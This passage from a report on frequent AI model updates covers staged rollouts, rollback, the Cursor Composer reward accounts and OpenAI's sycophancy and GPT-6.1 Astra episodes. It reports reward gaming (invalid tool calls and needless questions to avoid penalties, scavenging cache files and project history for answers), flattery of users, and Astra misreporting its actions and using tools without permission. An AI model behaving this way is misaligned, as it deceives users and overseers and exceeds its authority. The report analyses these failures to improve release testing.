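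Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not match the live environment closely enough, especially its tools. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original files and records of past tool calls. A classifier could then barely tell simulated sessions from real ones.

Forecasts of this kind may add little on a short cycle. Most five-hour updates will probably change rates only slightly, and when a rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the previous model's rate was the better forecast in six of nine categories. The developer could replay the same conversations through the old and new versions, so that errors common to both largely cancel out. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it covers only one answer per conversation.

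### Release to a small share of users

A staged rollout, whose first step engineers call a canary release, usually goes like this:

1. Before the trial, the developer chooses what to measure, sets the limits that would end the trial and decides who may stop it.
2. The service picks perhaps 1 per cent of users at random and gives them the candidate. Each user stays on the same version throughout, so that gradual effects have time to build up.
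3. The developer waits for a fixed time, known as a soak or bake period, even if the first hours look good. A full day covers the differences between day and night, and a week those between workdays and weekends.
4. Software compares these users with those on the current version, and switches everyone back if a measure crosses its limit.
5. If no measure does, the developer raises the share and waits again.
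6. After full release, a small holdout group may stay on the old version for months.

Both groups have to use the service at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was deployed than when a new model replaced it, though changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. A simultaneous comparison can still mislead. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data drift that prompts a developer to retrain a model may also corrupt the new version.

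An automatic stop rule needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate, repeated every hour for a day, would wrongly show a difference between two identical versions in about a quarter of trials. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore calls for sequential tests or fixed operational limits. Lonkar also bars the candidate from changing itself during the trial, since the developer would then be observing a version that never passed the earlier tests.

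Even a well-designed rule fails if the scores are wrong. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten candidates, in which good candidates improved the main measure by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. When the automatic evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25, a gate that relied on its scores accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the series. A gate that also measured the evaluator's error for each candidate, using a more reliable procedure, accepted no harmful candidates. But it rejected about a third of the good ones when scoring and error measurement each used 5,000 cases. The simulation tests only the statistics, and Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

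### A six-day rollout on a five-hour cycle

Suppose a service with 200,000 conversations a day releases a candidate to 1 per cent of users for 24 hours, then to 10 per cent for 48 hours, then to 50 per cent for 72 hours. If the service recognises every harmful answer, at each step it can detect a doubling in the rate of harms about ten times rarer than those it could detect at the step before.

| Step | Conversations with the candidate | Rarest of these harm rates whose doubling it would probably detect |
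|---|---|---|
| 1% for 24 hours | 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% for 48 hours | 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% for 72 hours | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A fault that harms an extra 1 in 100 conversations would cause about 20 extra harms on the first day, compared with 2,000 if everyone had received the candidate update at once. A fault that doubles a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would probably go undetected, as would any fault that takes more than six days to appear.

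The rollout lasts 144 hours. At one new candidate every five hours, the system produces about 29 more during that time, and the developer has to decide what to do with them.

One option is to bundle the updates. Each candidate builds on the last, and every six days the developer trials the newest one, with all its accumulated changes. The service keeps everything it has learned, but if the trial fails, any of 29 updates could be responsible. The developer can find the fault by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on, which takes about five tests. These tests are quick if the fault shows up offline, but take a month if each needs its own six-day rollout. A good update can also hide the damage from a bad one, and the feedback that trains each new candidate comes from outdated versions.

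The developer could instead put one candidate on trial and discard the other 28. If that candidate starts from the current version and contains a single update, the developer knows which update caused a failure. But the service then learns at about one twenty-ninth of the speed, and the computing used on the rest is wasted. Choosing the candidate with the highest test score also favours candidates that scored well by chance.

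Overlapping the trials works well for ordinary web features, because a user can try a new button and a new search page on the same day. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) notes that companies commonly assume that simultaneous experiments don't affect one another, and that interactions appear to be rare. But each answer from a model comes from one set of weights, so candidates have to divide the users among them. If a new rollout began every five hours, about 5 candidates would be at the 1 per cent step, 10 at the 10 per cent step and 14 at the 50 per cent step. Together they would need more than eight times as many users as the service has. Dividing the users equally among 29 candidates and the current version would give each about 40,000 conversations in six days, too few to detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000. And if an early candidate proves faulty, every later one that builds on it must be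 rolled back too.

Finally, the developer can update a private copy often and release public snapshots less often, as in the earlier idea of keeping unbounded learners private. The private copy learns every five hours from its own users, such as staff or volunteers, and each public snapshot goes through a full rollout. This keeps the feedback fresh, which was Cursor's reason for releasing so often. But the private users bear the risk of untested updates, and their work may not resemble other people's. The public also gets improvements later, and a fault in a snapshot is as hard to trace to one update as a fault in a bundle.

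For a shared model that could do serious harm, the private copy is probably the best of the four, because it allows fast learning without shortening the trial that protects the public. Skipping candidates makes more sense when the developer needs to know exactly what each update did.

### Updates that take a faster route

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers that received it, after bypassing the company's staged release. CrowdStrike's software runs on customers' computers with deep access to Windows. The company later explained that new versions of the software went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The 19 July update was of a different kind, containing rules for recognising new attack techniques, and these updates took a faster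 route. The Stack reports that an automatic validator checked them but that they did not go through the same stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. Several live updates then worked for the same reason. The July update was the first to require a particular value for that input, and the software crashed when it tried to read it. The validator had passed the update because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

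A release to a few computers would probably have revealed the fault quickly, since each computer crashed the next time Windows sent a common type of notification. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the affected software to be back online. CrowdStrike concluded that every such update needs a staged rollout. It began releasing them to successive groups of customers, with a waiting period after each group, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

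CrowdStrike had classed the rules as configuration data rather than code. AI companies can change a model's standing instructions just as quickly, and can also do damage by doing so. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep its answers short. It withdrew the instruction four days later. The Decoder reports that broader tests had by then found a 3 per cent drop in quality.

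This was one of three faults in Claude Code that spring. The others were a change to how much the model reasons by default and a caching bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for some time. Anthropic explains that each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Staff were using different builds from customers, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, soak periods and broader tests of every change to the instructions. Overlapping trials carry a similar risk, because a developer that doesn't record which users received which change may not be able to separate their effects.

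Small first releases don't catch every fault, either. Anthropic normally deploys to small groups first, yet three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the first complaints as hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the company did not investigate until late August. Claude runs on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, 2025), and the symptoms differed between them. A system updated every five hours would have gone through about 100 updates in the roughly three weeks between the first complaints and the investigation.

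These incidents show where staged release was missing or too weak, but not how many faults it prevents. For agents, the published work is mostly recommendations. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a proposal to put each version through replayed tasks, a closed test environment, a canary release and independent review before wider release.

### Effects that take months

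Google's advertising experiments show why some services keep a holdout long after a rollout has ended. Showing more ads may raise revenue at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones gradually stop paying attention to ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-Term*, conclude that the effect measured in a short experiment does not always predict the long-term effect.

To measure the slow change, the researchers had to separate it from the immediate effect of the extra ads, which varies with the season and with other changes to the service. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to do this:

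- **A period of equal treatment at the end.** One group sees the changed ads for months while another sees the usual ones. Then both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before, but the researchers learn the result only after the experiment has ended.
- **A fresh comparison group every day.** One group sees the changed ads throughout. Each day, a newly drawn group sees them for that day only. Both groups see the same thing that day, so a difference in clicking shows what the long exposure has done. The researchers can follow the change as it happens.

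The studies usually lasted about three months. For ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a curve close to

change after time t = L(1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the eventual change and k is a rate common to all ten. If half of the change took 30 days, a five-hour test would capture about 0.5 per cent of it and a six-day rollout about 13 per cent. The team also found that measures of ad quality available early on could predict the eventual effect. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited.

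An early measure can make a harmful update look like an improvement. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they can't find what they want, and later some of them leave. A chatbot whose answers become less complete might also receive more messages for a while.

A long-term holdout can reveal such effects, but a system updated every five hours goes through about 430 updates in three months, and the holdout measures only their combined effect.

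### When the service learns during the trial

A comparison becomes less reliable if both versions keep learning from the same pool of data. Suppose a candidate coding assistant often recommends a new software library. Its users' reactions enter the pool and train the comparison group's version, which starts recommending the library too. The measured difference between the versions then shrinks, even though the candidate has had a large effect.

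Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this on a recommendation service with millions of users. In a trial divided by country and covering 25 per cent of traffic, the new algorithm promoted recently published content. Among countries still on the old algorithm, people viewed more of this content where their interests overlapped more with those of people in the trial countries. This correlation is weaker evidence than a randomised result, but it fits the explanation that data from the trial had changed recommendations elsewhere.

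Shared data can also make the worse version look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses an algorithm that always recommends whatever has worked best so far. On its own, it may never discover a better option, and its losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, it can use the other's discoveries without taking the losses from failed experiments, so it can perform better than the other. If the developer then gives it to everyone, the experiments that led to those discoveries stop.

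A staged rollout can reveal this. If the average result across all users gets worse as more of them receive the version that seemed better, that version was probably the wrong choice. The developer should watch the overall average at each step as well as the gap between the groups. The proofs concern simple recommendation algorithms, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is when language models learn from users.

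The simplest remedy is to freeze both versions during the trial. If the trial compares two ways of learning, the developer can instead train each version only on data from its own users. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) explains that companies usually pool the data because a single database is easier to run and gives every model more to learn from. A candidate that learned from only 1 per cent of users might look worse only because it had less data. The developer can avoid this by giving each version its own 10 per cent of users and leaving the other 80 per cent out of the comparison. Alternatively, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting each example by how likely it is to have come from the group using that version.

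A frozen comparison version also becomes outdated. After six months it knows nothing about recent software releases, so the current version may look better overall even if it has become less safe. Replacing the comparison version solves this but can let small losses add up, as in bio-creep, so Lonkar requires a direct test of each new reference version against the one it replaces. The total permitted decline is then

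ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K,

where ε is the loss allowed relative to the latest reference and each ρ is the loss allowed at one replacement. If each of these is one percentage point and the developer replaces the reference every three months, the service may be up to five points worse after a year.

Users also learn how to phrase requests for the version they have, so a new version may do badly at first only because they aren't used to it. A waiting period gives them time to adjust. If the system stores memory, someone who leaves the trial keeps the notes that the candidate wrote, and those notes then influence the old version's answers. Google's method of drawing a new group every day would therefore not work for a chatbot with memory unless the service kept each version's notes separate.

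### What rollback leaves behind

A developer can withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update in 2025. But restoring the old weights does not undo the effects of the 342,000 conversations the candidate has had by the end of the six-day rollout.

| What remains | How the developer can respond | What may be impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as payments and emails | Refund the payment or send a correction | The recipient has already acted on the email |
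| Stored memories | Delete entries labelled with the candidate's version, or restore an earlier copy of the memory | An earlier copy also lacks the things users wanted the system to remember |
| Data from the trial | Exclude it from training | Users may have copied the candidate's answers into other work |
| Models trained on that data | Restart from a checkpoint that predates the trial | The service loses everything else it has learned since |

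If the service pools its data, all 29 candidates produced during the rollout may have learned from the faulty one. To find the affected models, the developer needs a record of which version produced each training example and which models were trained on it.

The old weights may also not work with other parts of the system that have changed. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, including any search index or data format that the model depends on. Lonkar wants developers to test the recovery procedure and identify irreversible actions before the trial begins. An agent that only summarises documents can go through an ordinary canary release, but one that can change records may need a shadow trial or a person to approve each action, because even a correct rollback can come after the harm is done. As Qi, Li and colleagues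 note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a minor error early in an agent's task can lead to actions with serious consequences.

### The cost of waiting

Delays and holdouts also keep improvements from users. The six-day rollout of a good candidate gives users as much benefit as 1.7 days of full release (0.01 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3), so they miss 4.3 days' worth. If the candidate would prevent 100 harmful answers a day at full release, about 430 that it could have prevented will still occur during the rollout. Whether the delay is justified depends on how often candidates are faulty and how much damage the faults would do.

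Delaying a security fix can do more harm, because attackers may exploit a known weakness in the meantime. CrowdStrike created its fast route to respond quickly to new attacks, and after the July 2024 failure it kept the route but added stages. The waiting periods can be much shorter in an emergency, since even an hour on 1 per cent of computers would probably have exposed the July 2024 fault.

An emergency path needs limits, or teams will start calling ordinary updates urgent. Lonkar recommends deciding in advance how much testing and approval each class of change requires. A developer could reserve the emergency path for narrow changes that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a type of request, switching off a tool or restoring an earlier version. Newly trained weights would still go through the full rollout. Automated tests would run in every case, and a named person would approve each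 use of the emergency path. To make sure the normal checks still take place, the change could expire after a week unless it had passed them.

Users in a long-term holdout also need security fixes. Where possible, the developer can put the fix in a filter that covers both versions, which protects the holdout group without ending the comparison.

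## What companies have reported about updating AI products from user feedback

Few companies have published how they train a product on its users' reactions, and fewer have described what went wrong. The two fullest accounts come from Cursor, which can release new weights several times a day, and OpenAI, which withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered people. OpenAI's update was a periodic release rather than continual learning, but its training also used user feedback.

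### How Cursor Tab learns when to suggest nothing

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts and suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions interrupt people's work, so the model also has to detect when there isn't enough information to predict the next change.

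One solution is a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product. It found that a small additional model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and that Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

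0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion only above that threshold. Rewards of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one would set the threshold at c. Choosing 25 per cent means judging that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

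The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79 from the new one, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

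Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million in that time, enough to measure the acceptance rate very precisely. But acceptance is only a rough guide to whether the code was right, because an accepted suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one.

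### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole tasks from a written request by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each update uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions.

Before release, Cursor runs each candidate through automated tests, including its own CursorBench. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that CursorBench's tasks come from its engineers' real coding sessions. The typical request is 390 characters long but requires changes to 181 lines, so the model has to work out what the engineer meant. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) says the company keeps the codebase behind most of these tasks out of training. Robinson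 suggests replacing a test once the leading models score around 90 per cent. That keeps the test difficult, but the company may still select many candidates with the same test before then, which gradually makes a held-out test less reliable as a measure of performance on new tasks.

Cursor releases a candidate if the tests show no significant regression. If "significant" means statistically significant, this is a "no detected harm" rule, which lets more faults through when there are fewer test cases. Jackson and colleagues do not give a margin or the number of test cases.

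In the reported live trials of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. These are modest gains on measures that matter to users, but the account doesn't include the length of the trials, the number of users or the margin of error. If 10 per cent of conversations had previously drawn a dissatisfied reply, and 3.13 per cent is a relative change, detecting the drop would take about 140,000 conversations per version. A single five-hour update presumably has a smaller effect, so confirming that it helps would take many more.

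### Why Cursor wants feedback on the newest version

Speed also helps the training itself. Both models learn by a method called policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights from

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J is the average reward, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. Training makes actions with a positive reward more likely and actions with a negative reward less likely. The estimate is correct only if the data is on-policy, meaning that the actions came from the model being trained.

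Jackson and colleagues warn that training on feedback about an older version of a model can overcorrect its behavior. Suppose users dislike Composer's long code comments, and one update shortens them. If the next update uses reactions to the older, wordier version, training will shorten the comments again, although they may already be the right length. Jackson and colleagues add that feedback from live use is noisy even when it is on-policy, meaning it comes from the version being trained, so each round needs a large batch.

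A developer could use on-policy data without updating every five hours. It could leave each version in place for a week and then train on the whole week's feedback. The data would still come from the current version, and the larger batch would contain less noise, but there would be one update a week instead of about 34. Reviewing a candidate before anyone uses it also slows updates, because there is no feedback to train its successor until the candidate has users.

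In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that waiting for feedback also leaves the training chips idle for long periods. In simulated training, Cursor avoids this by training on data from a slightly older version of the model.

Another advantage of simulation is that the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences between attempts. A real user's request yields only one attempt, and a strange answer spoils that person's work. Cassano therefore wants the model to be good before live training begins. Cursor first teaches it reasoning and tool use in simulation, then refines it with feedback from real users.

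### Two tricks that Composer learned

Composer twice learned to avoid a negative reward without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands it uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task.

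In the formula above, a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of zero. A broken call therefore worked like Tab's option of showing nothing, which is the best choice whenever every other option is likely to get a negative reward. Cursor had built that option into Tab on purpose but into Composer by accident. It fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

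Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, but it could not be penalised for code it never wrote, and nothing in the reward eventually discouraged further questions. This trick was harder to spot than the first because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Its staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but they have not published the new formula.

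### Which faults users expose and which they reward

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities for such tricks, since it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that live training also makes the tricks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each trick becomes, in effect, a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition".

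That "if" matters a great deal. Both tricks worked because the reward had failed to capture what users wanted. Users could see the needless questions, but their reactions did not stop the questions from becoming more common. Staff who were watching the rate of edits had to stop it.

Users' reactions correct some faults quickly. At the time of the account, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The table below shows what people can likely do in that hour about different faults.

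| Fault | What the user probably does within an hour | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run, or an edit to the wrong file | Undoes the edit or complains | The fault becomes rarer |
| A needless question | Answers it, perhaps with some irritation | Little, unless the reward includes the irritation or the missing edit |
| A security weakness, or code that fails only under heavy load | Keeps the edit | The fault may become more common |
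| A false statement that all the tests pass | Believes it and moves on | The fault may become more common |
| Agreement with a bad design | Is pleased | The fault may become more common |

Cursor's argument is convincing for the first row and weak for the last three. Measuring whether an edit stays in the code for weeks would catch some of the delayed faults, but only many versions later. Williams and colleagues observed false claims of success in a laboratory experiment, where a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to say that failed bookings had gone through.

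Cursor has other sources of information. Robinson describes written comments from users, reports from engineers who work with the models all day, and tests of when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust the user's decision. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tricks that Cursor found without any users, through AI agents that monitor training. During simulated training, the model was supposed to rebuild deleted features of a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. While preparing a later model, Cursor also caught agents searching a project's history or the web for finished solutions. It now removes the history and restricts which websites agents can reach during tests.

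Such monitoring can happen before release, so it does not expose users to the fault. It cannot entirely replace live feedback because a model can sometimes tell that its environment is artificial and then behaves differently, as Cassano observes.

Feedback is also likely to slow down. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They hope the feedback will be clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit, but it will also be less specific about what went wrong. In Cursor's example, a session includes hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly changes the final reward. To correct such mistakes, the company inserts a hint at the point of the error and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint.

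Cassano says that Cursor first wanted to shorten the training cycle and will later have to lengthen it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a newer model, developed with SpaceXAI, whose reinforcement learning focused on problems that take many hours. If users delegate tasks of that length, a five-hour round will end before many of them are finished. The quickest tasks would then supply most of the feedback, and a fault that occurs only in long projects would rarely show up in it.

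### How OpenAI released an update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update was one of five major ones GPT-4o had received in about a year. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

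The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account that followed within days.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The candidate does well in automated tests and a small live trial. Some expert testers feel that its behaviour is slightly off. OpenAI decides to release it. |
| Thursday 24 April | The general rollout begins. |
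| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete. |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use. By Sunday it is clear that something is wrong, and late that night the company changes the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday 2 May | The longer account appears. |

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the thumbs data probably increased the flattery. In some cases, what ChatGPT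 remembered about a user also increased it, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Why good results outweighed the testers' unease

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Separate safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm and with sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

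The small live trial was a poor test for flattery because it relied on users' reactions. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery raised the ratings in training, it would raise them in the trial too. A larger or longer trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing that it came from flattery.

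The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. They talked to the model at length and judged how it behaved, a process informally called a vibe check. Some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the testers' impression. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, considers this the biggest mistake in the episode.

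Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that, two weeks before the update, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. OpenAI's account does not mention a shortage of time, and it is unclear whether the cut affected this update. More time alone might not have prevented the release, since testers had already expressed unease before the launch. It would have helped if someone had used the time to design a test for what made them uneasy.

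Cursor and OpenAI both used people's immediate reactions as a reward and then used similar reactions to judge the result. Programmers can often check an edit by running the code. Somebody who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job or stop seeing a relative has no such test, and may discover months later that the advice was bad. So immediate approval is a much poorer guide to quality in personal conversations than in coding. OpenAI later admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

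The slower schedule did make recovery easier, because no later model had replaced the faulty one when OpenAI restored the previous version. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback. A system updated every five hours would have produced about 24 more candidates in that time, each trained on ratings from people the model had just flattered.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

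In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised better automated tests and live trials, more informative announcements and, in some cases, an early "alpha" trial for volunteers.

OpenAI carried out the first promise within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test in which models respond to a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons for longer 0.040. In early live trials, the main model's answers were sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75 per cent less often for paying users.

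The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the test scores answers in the same way, part of the gain may come from the model avoiding only the flattery that the scorer can recognise. Live conversations are better evidence than a fixed set of messages, but they don't reveal flattery that the scorer always misses.

OpenAI has also examined some smaller updates more openly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model and adds a test for emotional reliance. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October version, and it reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

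In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, which is the clearest sign that behaviour can now stop a launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less likely than before to give up on difficult tasks, but it did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting its actions.

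Astra asked too few questions and pressed on, whereas Composer asked too many as a way to avoid risky work. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. A release gate that measured only one of these could approve a model that had become much worse at the other.

The hardest part of OpenAI's 2025 promise was to block a launch because of people's impressions even when the numbers looked good. Astra's numbers didn't look good, so its cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep that part of the promise. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much weight hands-on testing now carries in a decision.

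OpenAI continuously trains one part of ChatGPT, the router that launched with GPT-5 and chooses which of several models should answer each request. It learns from signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers prove correct. The router doesn't write the answers, so a bad update to it can do less damage than one to the main model. A bad update could still cause it to send a difficult medical question to a model less able to answer it.

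### How a reward for one personality affected the others

OpenAI took longer to explain why ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often than to explain its flattery. The company first measured the increase in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. Staff were checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that the words had become more common but did not consider the increase alarming.

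Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed how many came from the "Nerdy" personality. It then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The words also got into the data used to train GPT-5.5. A search of that data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

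OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first measurement. A system updated every five hours would have gone through nearly 600 updates in that time. OpenAI could trace the habit because it involved a few unusual words that software could count.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. If all customers share the same weights, a habit the model learns from one firm's feedback could affect the others. Reviewers would therefore need to test an update on users whose feedback did not contribute to it. Separate weights for each customer would keep the habit from spreading, but reviewers would have many more versions to test.

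### What companies' own accounts can establish

These accounts show that certain faults can occur in real products, and they include details that only the company could have observed. They cannot show how common the faults are. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o and reported one serious failure, but the share of faulty updates could be higher than a fifth, because others may have had faults that nobody noticed or published. Cursor describes two tricks but does not say how many updates it checked for them.

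OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is better supported than its explanation of the flattery. It traced the goblins by comparing rewards for answers to the same tasks, which is fairly strong evidence of the cause. Its explanation of the flattery was an "early assessment", and it did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, then published a longer account in which it described a combination of changes and disclosed that testers had been uneasy. The company had little to gain from that admission, so the admission deserves more trust than a favourable performance figure that nobody outside the company can check.

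Published cases also tend to involve conspicuous faults, such as flattery, goblins and a falling rate of edits, which are easy to recognise once somebody looks. None of these accounts describes a company tracing a harm that took a year to appear back to one update. Such harms may be rare, or companies may be unable to find them.

Even obvious faults can be hard to trace. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes. It reports that the changes affected three of the company's products but not the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly, so the model's weights were not the cause. If the weights had also been changing every five hours, investigators would have had another possible cause to rule out.

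## Medical devices approved with a plan for future changes

Companies that update chatbots and coding assistants set their own standards for updates, but medical device manufacturers in the United States need the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. They can now get that permission before developing the change, by submitting a plan that describes the future changes and the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. This is the most developed official scheme for reviewing updates in advance.

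### From locked algorithms to approved plans

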